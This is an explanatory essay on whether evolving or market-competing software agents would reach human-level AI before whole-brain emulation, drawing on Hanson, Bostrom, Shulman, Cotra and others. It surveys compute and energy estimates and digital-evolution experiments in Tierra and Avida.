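# Would evolving or competing software agents reach human-level AI before whole-brain emulation?

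## What are the two routes, and what does the argument claim?

Digital evolution and whole-brain emulation are two proposed routes to human-level AI, meaning software that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. In digital evolution, computers repeatedly copy programs with small changes and keep the copies that do best. In whole-brain emulation, engineers would scan a particular human brain in enough detail to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would. Nobody has reached human level by either route. Since the 1990s, writers on the future of AI have disagreed about whether emulation would arrive before other kinds of machine intelligence, and some have argued that evolving, competing programs would reach human level sooner.

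Suppose a program on a rented server writes product descriptions for online shops. It earns 55 dollars a month and the server costs 40. The surplus builds up until it pays for a second server, where a copy starts work with a few of its instructions altered. If the copy earns more than its parent, it multiplies in turn. If it earns only 30 dollars, it cannot cover its rent and stops running. In most digital evolution, an engineer writes a fitness function, a rule that scores programs to decide which ones the computer copies. Here the program's bank balance determines whether it is copied. Such a program is a software agent, meaning that it chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Mark Miller, a computer scientist, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, used the term "direct market" for a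 market in which the programs themselves earn money, pay for computing and multiply if they profit.

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how whole-brain emulation would work. Technicians freeze a brain or vitrify it (cool it into a glass-like solid), cut it into thin slices and feed the slices through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software then recovers a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections. The map shows only structure, so programmers combine it with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a large supercomputer. Translation here means the step from structure to behaviour. An emulation reproduces what a particular brain would do, while a simulation reproduces only some features of brain activity, such as its rhythms.

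Neither route requires a theory of how intelligence works. The economist Robin Hanson compared emulation to porting software in *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy*. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can move it to a new kind of machine without understanding the program itself. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. Bostrom made a similar point about genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by mutation, recombination and selection. With these, a great deal of hardware can, up to a point, substitute for mathematical insight. He counted this against the method because its users could succeed without fully understanding what they were building. Both routes do need more modest knowledge, namely good models of neurons for emulation and, for evolution, an environment in which greater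 ability is an advantage.

### The argument in steps

The case for evolution arriving first runs as follows.

1. Selection can produce ability that nobody designed.
2. Programs can reproduce far faster than animals, and the internet offers them tasks and rewards.
3. Emulation must wait until scanning, translation and computing are all good enough.
4. So evolved agents will reach human level before emulations do.

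Miller and Drexler open *Comparative Ecology* by pointing out that human bodies and languages are more complex than anything people can design, and that both evolved. Danny Hillis, a pioneer of parallel computers, thought that "you could evolve an intelligence" by letting programs evolve alongside parasites that prey on them. Evolution has produced human intelligence once, on Earth, but that may not mean computers could repeat it. The results of digital evolution so far are a more direct test.

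The claim about speed assumes that agents can be copied quickly, which is easy, and that the tasks and rewards on the internet would favour general ability over a narrow skill at making money, which is much less obvious. The second assumption raises the problem of how a market of competing programs could become intelligent at all. The presence of many agents online also does not show that they are evolving. They would be evolving only if the successful ones left altered copies and those copies improved.

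Whole-brain emulation becomes possible once the last of its three requirements is met. When that happens depends on what emulating a human brain would take and on how fast brain mapping and simulation are progressing.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them. Let *g* be the time that one generation of programs takes, and *N* the number of generations between today's programs and a human-level one. Let *t* stand for the time until each requirement of emulation is good enough. Evolved agents come first only if

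*N* × *g* < the largest of (*t*-scanning, *t*-translation, *t*-computing).

The premises make the generation time *g* small but don't specify the number of generations *N*. At one generation a minute, a computer runs about 526,000 generations a year, so a million generations take about two years and a billion take about 1,900. But *g* need not be small when a market selects the programs. If a program has to trade for a month before its balance shows whether it is any good, a million generations take more than 80,000 years. Larger populations might reduce *N*, but they cost money and don't shorten the month of trading. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the scientist and novelist David Brin judged that full-scale competitive evolution would need far more computing than the alternatives, because somebody has to supply a whole environment and many competitors.

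### Where the argument comes from

No standard text appears to set out this whole argument, so it is assembled here from work that different people did for different purposes, some of it very old. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* traces the idea of evolving machines to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), market economics drives the process, with people improving machines because it pays them to. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, described to a Cambridge debating club a learning machine that could make others like itself. Its descendants would vary slightly, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. Marshall's machine is similar to the program that writes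 product descriptions, except that it needs fuel where the program needs rented computing.

Miller and Drexler applied the idea to software in 1988. They said they wanted to learn how to build systems that would develop "increasingly effective (even intelligent) computation" without anyone designing the result. To that end, they compared markets with biological and political ecosystems and with a tournament of game-playing programs.

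Hanson started the dispute about order with a 1994 article, in which he argued that if designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest tasks there is, "uploads", his word for emulations, may well come first. He held to this in a later blog post, *How Good 99% Brains?*, writing that he was "not very optimistic" about human-level AI before emulations. The essayist Tim Tyler took the opposite view in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, which lists Hanson's article among its references. He argued that other ways of making intelligent machines would arrive "well before" emulation became feasible, but he had engineering in mind and said little about evolution. *Lena, or the road not taken*, an essay written in hindsight, grants that in 2000 brain mapping offered a plausible path to digital intelligence, from worm to fly to mouse to human, while engineered intelligence looked several conceptual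 breakthroughs away, but concludes that the field went another way.

A few people have come close to combining these claims. Brian Atkins (1998), in a post to the Extropians mailing list, called evolution inside a realistic virtual world "the only path to a human-level AI", but did not compare its timing with that of emulation. The biologist Thomas Ray, creator of Tierra, a digital ecosystem of self-copying programs, comes closer. In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy* he attacked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's proposal to make intelligent machines by copying human brains into computers. According to a blog summary of his views, *Machines won't be reading Plato any time soon*, he thought that much of human intelligence depends on subtle chemistry that a wiring map would miss, and that the most promising approach was to create digital life and let it evolve on its own. His objection concerns whether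 copying would work, and is only indirectly a forecast about dates.

The closest thing to a plain statement of the argument is a post by the Reddit user Versepelles in *CMV*, a thread on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Versepelles proposed that AI would become sentient long before anyone digitised a human, because networks can evolve much as living things did, "but much faster". Versepelles is a self-described amateur, and this version leaves out markets and is about sentience, whereas the usual argument is about ability. One commenter asked how anybody could score a program for understanding without already having something that understands. Another asked how long each candidate must run before it is fair to discard it, and noted that this wait recurs with every generation. Versepelles partly conceded the second point and withdrew the claim that evolved AI was sure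 to be first. A third participant answered that a generation on a computer can take a fraction of a second, which is true of copying but ignores the time needed for testing.

### Three versions of the claim

"AI will come before emulation" can mean three things, which people sometimes confuse. The strict version is that competition among the agents themselves produces human-level ability before emulation arrives. The tool version is that engineers who use evolutionary search as one method among others reach human-level AI before emulation. The order claim is only that some AI not copied from a brain, however made, comes before emulation. The order claim follows from either of the other two but implies neither.

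Suppose a company releases a model that does nearly all office work as well as the staff who used to do it, while the best brain laboratories still cannot emulate a mouse. The company's engineers trained the model by gradient descent, which computes how each adjustable number in a model affects its error and then shifts all of them to reduce it. No programs competed for customers, multiplied or died out during the training. The order claim would be entirely true, but this would not support the strict version, because the process it describes never took place. Tyler's favourite comparison has the same limit. Engineers flew without copying birds, which is good evidence that one can fly without copying birds, but not that aeroplanes developed through reproduction and selection.

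Tyler held the order claim but saw little promise in the strict version. In a talk on genetic algorithms, he said that the dream of evolutionary optimisation had "pretty miserably failed", and that random change is a particularly stupid way to search when an engineer can usually beat it. He did take one market scenario seriously. In *The Awakening Marketplace* he described a stock market in which machines do a growing share of the trading until a single AI, spread over many countries, solves most of the problem of where to invest. Competition matters a good deal in that scenario, but if trading firms employ people to build and improve the machines, it is closer to the tool version.

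Miller and Drexler's proposal raises the same difficulty. In *Comparative Ecology*, they insist that trials need not be random and that a market can use both design and selection. People, or programs able to plan, invent the variations, and the market selects among them. This makes it hard to tell how much of the resulting ability to credit to competition. A fair test would be to remove the human programmers. If the agents kept improving, the strict version would have some support. If progress stopped, that would show that evolution had been a tool the programmers were using.

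Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, separates three pathways: AI built from the ground up, "neuromorphic" AI based loosely on principles of the human brain, and emulation. Neuromorphic AI is a borderline case for the order claim, but it copies no particular person's brain, so it belongs with the AI that is not an emulation. Bostrom expected work on emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. If so, money spent on copying brains could help make the order claim true.

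### What counts as human-level, and as first

The survey of AI researchers that Bostrom cites counted a machine as human-level if it could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. This is a lower bar than "nearly all mental work" because it covers only most professions, but a higher one because many professions also require physical work. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* requires only that a system be neither clearly below nor clearly above the human level, which leaves the boundaries vague. Hanson's article suggests an economic test. If cutting human labour by a substantial fraction would also cut the value of what the economy produces by a substantial fraction, human-level AI has not arrived, however many separate tasks computers do better than people.

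The choice among these standards affects which route is likely to come first. A working emulation would have a person's full range of abilities from the start, whereas an evolved agent could surpass people at bookkeeping years before it could run a meeting. Lowering the standard therefore brings the date for evolved agents forward but hardly changes the date for emulation, which gives anyone defending the argument a motive to lower it.

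Whether a market has reached human-level intelligence also depends on whether we measure the whole market or a single agent. Miller and Drexler imagine sealing an ecosystem in a box, passing problems in through a window and rating its intelligence by the range it can solve. A box of algae and fish scores poorly, one holding a clever person scores better, and one holding an industrial civilisation scores better still. By that measure, a market of mediocre programs could reach human level even if no single program came close. An emulation is one mind, so the fairer comparison is with a single agent, unless the market as a whole can do the jobs that a person does.

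"First" could mean the first demonstration or the first affordable use. Hanson chose affordable use. The "dawn" in his article is the day when uploads can earn enough as workers to attract investment in making them in quantity. Suppose a laboratory runs one faithful emulation at a hundredth of normal speed, on a machine that costs more per hour than the person ever earned in a year. Emulation would then have been demonstrated first, but evolved agents might still reach affordable use first. For agents in a direct market, the two dates nearly coincide, because a program that cannot cover its computing costs is eliminated before anyone can demonstrate it. Comparing the first profitable agent with the first laboratory emulation therefore favours emulation.

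## Does the fact that evolution produced human minds mean computers could repeat it?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan, and several writers have taken this as evidence that engineers can produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought the existence of intelligent animals should give similar confidence about intelligent machines. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument in a form that makes it easier to test:

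1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. The second premise rests on the idea that evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do the same thing much faster. He accepted that someone could dispute this premise by arguing that evolution needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck.

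Chalmers's conclusion does not specify how the AI would be made. He named brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible methods, and doubted only the last. His argument alone therefore gives no reason to expect evolved agents before emulations.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments that are easy to confuse. Their "argument from problem difficulty" is that if a blind process produced a human-level mind without extreme difficulty, designs for such minds cannot be very rare, so engineers will probably find one by some method. Their "argument from evolutionary algorithms" is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the selection in our evolutionary past.

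Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms supports digital evolution as a route. The argument from problem difficulty also needs a premise about how clever engineers are, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need to mention evolution. Both arguments assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

### Could it have been luck?

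Evolution produced human minds, but that doesn't show it was likely to. Suppose intelligence arises on only one in 10^1000 (a 1 followed by a thousand zeros) planets with life. The inhabitants of the lucky planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence arose on nearly every planet with life. No one is around to observe the planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence. This is called an observation selection effect. If Earth was extremely lucky, a computer could repeat the whole history of life many times and never produce anything intelligent.

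Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from a reference class of observers, such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". The self-indication assumption is that your existence is also evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, heads and tails are equally likely before you learn this. The probability of heads then rises to 100/101, because everybody is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails. With self-indication added, tails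 starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this and leaves the two equally likely.

The reasoning in the coin example also applies to how hard intelligence is to evolve. Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved is not evidence about the difficulty, because every member of the class evolved. Under self-indication, the easy hypothesis becomes 10^1000 times more likely relative to the hard one, because it implies 10^1000 times as many observers like us.

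Self-indication thus preserves the evolutionary argument, but it has implications that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom note that a person who accepts it should still be confident that intelligence evolves easily even if the biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. They must also be certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided they initially gave this any probability above zero. The assumption does not favour the easiest evolution possible, because if intelligence usually arose quickly, few observers would live on a planet where it took 4.5 billion years. To give the biological evidence more weight, one would have to find facts that the selection effect does not guarantee.

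### Evidence from other animals and from timing

The existence of other intelligent animals is one such fact. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our line of ancestors, but not that it evolved in any other. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Biologists call the independent development of similar abilities in separate lineages convergent evolution.

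Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving a crow's abilities from a simple nervous system probably did not take extraordinary luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman leaves three possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. It may be a hard step beyond crow or chimpanzee intelligence. Or the worm-like ancestor may already have had an unusually extensible brain, which all its descendants inherited.

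The fact that no other species has reached human level is only weak evidence that the final step is hard, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. People have already driven many species extinct. Clever animals are also not necessarily close to general intelligence. Chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody can extend one into a general intelligence, and an octopus's brain might have similar limits.

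The age of the Earth provides separate evidence. Call an evolutionary step "hard" if it would typically take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. If Earth had about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion when people appeared, then among planets like Earth that produce intelligence at all, the share that do so as early as Earth did is

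(4.4 / 5.5)^*n* = 0.8^*n*.

This probability is 21% for seven hard steps, according to Hanson's calculations as reported by Shulman and Bostrom. It falls to about 1% for 20 steps and about two in ten billion for 100. Earth's history is therefore compatible with a few hard steps but not with hundreds. Under the model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

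The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar facts, that most planets like ours probably never produce intelligence. He saw no particular reason for the typical time intelligence takes to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier, so it is probably much longer. Shulman and Bostrom call the overall picture under self-sampling "mixed".

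If evolution needed luck to produce human minds, the difficulty for a programmer depends on which steps needed it. If the hard steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, a programmer can skip them, because software needs neither. If the hard step was the nervous system, a programmer can skip that too by starting with artificial neurons, provided that these capture whatever made real ones useful. Luck in getting from crow-level to human-level intelligence would be harder to avoid, because that is the part a programmer would be trying to reproduce.

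### How much computing a rerun would take

Shulman and Bostrom used three inputs to estimate the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They measured it in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. FLOP refers to a total number of operations.

- **Neurons.** About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Giving each of them the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, makes 10^24 neurons. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, for a total of 10^25.
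- **Time.** Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To get through a billion years in one year, the computer has to run 10^9 times faster than life did.
- **Cost per neuron.** A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS. A Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and more detailed models take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Treating groups of neurons as units might cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model.

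Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS for a run lasting one year. The upper end follows from their inputs, since 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × about 10^10 FLOPS per neuron is 10^44. But the lower end appears to be a thousand times too low, because 1 FLOPS per neuron, the least demanding case they describe, gives 10^34.

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the printed range is roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. Correcting the lower end raises it to 3 × 10^41. As of September 2025, the largest training run estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold every year, it would reach the lower end of the printed range in about 17 years, the corrected lower end in about 21, and the upper end in about 35. A more recent figure for the largest run would barely change these estimates, since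 starting from a run five times bigger shortens each by only one year.

Growth at that rate is unlikely to last for 17 years, because the largest run would have to become about 600 billion times larger. Shulman and Bostrom reported that ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that pace, they would become about 340 times more powerful in 17 years, and most of the remaining growth would have to come from spending more. If the largest run now costs 100 million dollars, closing the gap would require spending more than a thousand times the world's annual economic output. Shulman and Bostrom expected specialised chips and longer runs to contribute only a few more factors of ten.

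### Other estimates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation in a forecast of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological comparisons to guess how much computing it would take to train such a system. One of these, the "evolution anchor", assumes that training would take as much computing as evolution has performed since the first neurons, according to Epoch AI's summary.

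*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out Cotra's arithmetic. She multiplied 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 FLOPS per animal, about the rate of a nematode worm's nervous system, to get 10^41 FLOP. This is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, which is some reason to trust the correction. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% and treated it as a soft upper bound, because she expected methods designed by people to be at least as efficient as natural selection.

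Both calculations depend on rough counts of small animals. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018) put the number of neurons on Earth at 10^23 to 10^24. Using that estimate would make Shulman and Bostrom's totals 10 to 100 times smaller.

Ahuja and Schmidt also describe estimates that do not involve counting neurons. The researcher Ege Erdil calculated how much computing the sunlight reaching Earth could have powered, after allowing for the inefficiency of living things, and got 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt redid the calculation using the efficiency of the human body and got about 2 × 10^40. A blogger called Meandering Moose argued that a true upper bound must include every atom of every organism and its surroundings. At one FLOP per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt consider far too low, this comes to 10^60.

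| Estimate | Total FLOP | Years to reach it at fivefold yearly growth from 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end as printed | 3 × 10^38 | 17 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, energy use of the human body | 2 × 10^40 | 19 |
| Cotra, evolution anchor | 10^41 | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end corrected | 3 × 10^41 | 21 |
| Erdil, energy from the sun | 10^45 | 26 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper end | 3 × 10^51 | 35 |
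| Meandering Moose, every atom | 10^60 | 48 |

The years differ much less than the totals because steady exponential growth would close even enormous gaps in relatively little time. The right-hand column is therefore reliable only if that growth continues.

### The energy bill

The roboticist Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity*, asked how much energy it would take to evolve a human-equivalent AI. He began with a simulated robot with about as many artificial neurons as the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302. Simulating it takes about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times what a real organism of that size uses. A network as complex as a human brain might take 10^10 to 10^12 times more. From this he estimated that simulating and testing one human-level candidate would take about 0.1 exajoules (10^17 joules).

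Evolution has to test many candidates, so Winfield multiplied the energy needed for one test by the number of generations, the population size, the number of species evolving together and the number of times the whole process would have to restart after failing. He estimated the product of these four factors at one million, which he called very optimistic. The total was 100,000 exajoules. People used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so at that rate the project would take all the world's energy for about 200 years.

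A million candidates is a small number here. It allows only a thousand generations of a thousand individuals, with a single species and no failed runs. For comparison, Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. However, Winfield assumed that every candidate would need a human-sized brain, although the early generations would be much simpler. More efficient chips would also reduce the resources needed.

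But chips cannot improve forever. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Erdil assumed 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP in his estimate. At that rate, a computer working at the physical limit would need 90 to 900 exajoules to perform 3 × 10^38 FLOP, the lowest total in the table. That is about as much energy as the world uses in a year. The corrected figure of 3 × 10^41 FLOP would need a thousand times more. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get below this limit. Without it, repeating evolution neuron by neuron is infeasible even with perfect machines, and the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on finding a method that needs far less computation.

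### What could make it cheaper

Evolution selected for many traits besides intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, rapid growth and survival on little food, and a bigger brain often made these harder. It also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Engineers could select for problem-solving alone, give the programs gradually harder tests and stop each test as soon as the result was clear. Shulman and Bostrom think such measures could greatly reduce the computation needed, but they could not say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

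The answer depends almost entirely on which of these is right. If the search would take 3 × 10^41 FLOP without any savings, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude leaves a gap that fivefold yearly growth in compute would close in 14 years. A saving of 10 orders shortens this to about 7 years, and 15 orders would bring the requirement below the compute used in the largest run known in September 2025. With a saving of 25 orders, a single graphics card could run the search in minutes. People have run much larger evolutionary searches than that without producing a human-level mind, so at least the combination of 3 × 10^41 FLOP and a 25-order saving must be wrong.

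Engineers don't need to reinvent cells or metabolism, which took evolution billions of years. Shulman and Bostrom, like Cotra, already leave those years out by starting their count at the first neurons, so this popular shortcut doesn't reduce their estimates further.

The savings also affect which version of the claim a success would support. Most of them require a person to decide what to select for and to design the tests, so a human-level program evolved this way would support the tool version but not the strict one. In a direct market, nobody makes those choices, and much of the selection could be wasted on traits that have little to do with intelligence, as happened in natural evolution.

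### What the estimates leave out

Shulman and Bostrom counted the computation needed to simulate brains, but not bodies or a world for them to live in. Natural evolution took place in the physical world, which did not have to be simulated. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra*, raised the same objection to Cotra's estimate and argued that her figure might therefore be too low to serve as an upper bound.

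Cotra had considered the computing needed to simulate the environment, but thought the brains would probably still account for most of the total. As she understood it, programs that play video games use roughly as much computing as the games themselves. One commenter on Sempere's post tried to estimate the computing needed for a whole planet. Cotra's figures imply about 10^25 FLOPS for all the brains, so another 4 × 10^24 for the world would raise the total by only about 40%. Spread over the Earth's surface, the extra computing would provide about 10^12 FLOPS for each ten-metre square, comparable to a good graphics card. But if every nematode needed a graphics card, the total would rise by about seven orders of magnitude.

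Nobody knows how detailed a simulated world must be for intelligence to evolve in it. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the simplest such world, but made little progress and gave up. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment would look much like nature, and think an artificial one that rewards abstract reasoning could work better and need less computation. That seems plausible, but someone would have to design it, and a badly designed world might reward tricks that work nowhere else.

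The estimate also leaves out failed runs. If Earth was lucky to evolve intelligence, one simulated history would probably not be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil put the correction for this at no more than six orders of magnitude. He also argued that it might be zero if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed within the last 10 million years. A correction of six orders of magnitude would add between eight and nine years at fivefold annual growth, and longer at slower rates.

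Yampolskiy (2018) found in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* that, despite decades of attempts, nobody had evolved a nontrivial program from scratch without human help. After considering several explanations, he concluded that evolving one takes too much computing. Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* quotes his estimate that all the DNA in the biosphere could perform about 10^39 operations per second, some 10^22 times the processing power of Tianhe-2, a leading supercomputer of the 2010s. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because most of that activity keeps bacteria and plants alive and has nothing to do with intelligence.

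Another explanation on Yampolskiy's list is more worrying for the evolutionary route. Selection works by small improvements, so each step towards a better program has to be at least slightly useful. But changing one instruction in a working program usually breaks it, and there may be no path of small improvements from simple programs to intelligent ones. If there is no such path, more computing power would help little, and engineers would first need to find a kind of program that selection can improve gradually.

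## What has evolution inside computers produced so far?

For decades, people have tested whether selection can improve programs by small steps. Most of their experiments repeat the same loop of copying, altering, scoring and selecting. Suppose the task is to sort ten numbers. The computer starts with a hundred random programs and scores each by how many numbers it leaves in the right place. It then deletes the worst fifty, replaces them with altered copies of the best fifty, and scores the new set.

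In this example, a person decided beforehand what counts as better by writing the fitness function. The alternative is to have no score and let self-copying programs share a computer's memory and processor, so that those that copy themselves most successfully become more common. Thomas Ray, who created Tierra, preferred this approach. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that selection by preset criteria "can never be as creative as natural selection", because organisms that are free to exploit one another will find ways of surviving that no person would think of rewarding. The strict version of the claim needs something like Ray's approach, since it holds that competition among the agents produces the ability. The tool version is compatible with either approach.

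### Tierra and its parasites

Random changes usually break ordinary programs, so Ray designed Tierra, a virtual computer whose programs break less easily. Its language has only 32 instructions. A program jumps to other code by searching nearby for a matching pattern instead of using a numerical address, so the jump still works if the code has moved.

Ray began each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which he had written to do nothing except copy itself. Its descendants took turns on the processor and soon filled most of a memory of 60,000 instructions. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mainly old ones and ones that kept making errors. Ray also added random copying errors, at a rate of about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

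Parasites appeared in Tierra within the first few million instructions. A program in Tierra calculates its own length by finding the patterns that mark its beginning and end. In one case, a mutation turned the pattern marking the copying routine into the pattern marking the end. The program then calculated its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring of that length, which had no copying routine. These offspring could still reproduce by using a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra allows programs to run their neighbours' code. When conditions favoured small programs, the parasites outcompeted their hosts. But once hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, and their numbers fell until the hosts recovered.

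An arms race followed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions overcame the resistance. Then came "hyper-parasites", which captured the parasites' processor time, used it to copy themselves and drove the parasites extinct. Among the close relatives that remained, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs. Finally, programs of 27 instructions slipped between these cooperating neighbours and took over their processors.

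Ray designed none of this, so Tierra supports the premise that selection can produce abilities nobody designed. But nearly all of them were ways for a program to copy itself with less code or with another program's code, because it gained nothing by being able to do anything else.

Tierra also stopped evolving. Ray reported in *Evolution of Complexity*, a paper from around the turn of the millennium, that it "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". He thought the community as a whole arguably became more complex before then, but the individual programs generally did not.

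### Network Tierra

Ray noticed that much of the increase in the complexity of life on Earth came in a few major transitions, such as the origin of sex and of multicellular bodies. In the 1990s he tried to set off a similar transition with Network Tierra, which ran on many connected computers. The programs could use only the processor time that each machine's user left idle. That time varied by machine and hour, so programs could benefit from gathering information and moving between machines.

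In Network Tierra, a "cell" is one of several threads that run the same program's code at the same time. Cells that execute different parts of the code are of different types. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes a starting organism with ten cells. Two copied the code, while the other eight collected data about conditions on other machines and chose where to send the offspring. Ray had written both cell types himself, and the experiment would count as a success if evolution added a third type.

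In early runs the sensors were faulty, and natural selection removed them. Ray (1998), in *Non-functional Sensory System*, described a typical result, an organism with 256 identical reproductive cells that moved between machines at random and used only 125 of the 4,352 bytes in its code. After Ray's team repaired the sensors, the sensory cells survived indefinitely. Ray (1998), in *Functional Sensory System*, also reported that genes sometimes duplicated and the two copies then diverged in structure and function, a process biologists consider important in the evolution of complex organisms. In some organisms the sensory cells split into two types with different tasks, raising the total number of cell types from two to three.

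Going from two cell types to three is a real but small increase in complexity. The early runs also show that selection will remove an elaborate ability once its benefits no longer outweigh its drawbacks. An agent whose broad abilities used extra processor time would similarly lose to a narrow one wherever the breadth brought no benefit.

Ray did not claim that digital evolution would lead to AI. He wrote that evolving programs had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. He would call digital evolution a spectacular success if its potential came within a few orders of magnitude of natural evolution's, but it would "lose its luster" if it fell short by ten orders of magnitude. He saw no evidence favouring either outcome.

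### Avida and the steps on the way

Programs that evolved in Avida, a system similar to Tierra, could do something besides reproduce. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability arises. Programs in Avida copy themselves with errors and compete for space, as in Tierra. They can also earn extra processor time by performing logical operations on 32-bit strings, and the researchers decide which operations earn it.

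The researchers rewarded nine operations. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The language has only one logical instruction, "nand", which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. A program needs at least five nands, coordinated with other instructions, to perform EQU. Performing one of the simplest operations doubled a program's processor time, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

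Each population began with 3,600 identical programs that could reproduce but could not perform any of the nine operations. The populations then evolved for about 16,000 generations, measured by how fast the original program reproduced. Lenski and colleagues compared three ways of giving rewards:

| Operations rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler operations | 124 of 360 (34%) |
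| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they produced more different programs, an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million where every operation earned a reward.

A simplified calculation shows why the intermediate rewards matter. Suppose a task requires 18 particular instructions in order, and the language has 26 instructions, as Avida's does. A random search for the whole sequence would take about 26^18, or 3 × 10^25, attempts. If every three correct instructions bring a reward, selection can preserve each group while the search continues. Each group takes about 26^3 = 17,576 attempts, so all six take about 105,000. Many different programs can perform EQU, so the real numbers are less extreme, but intermediate rewards still shorten the search in the same way.

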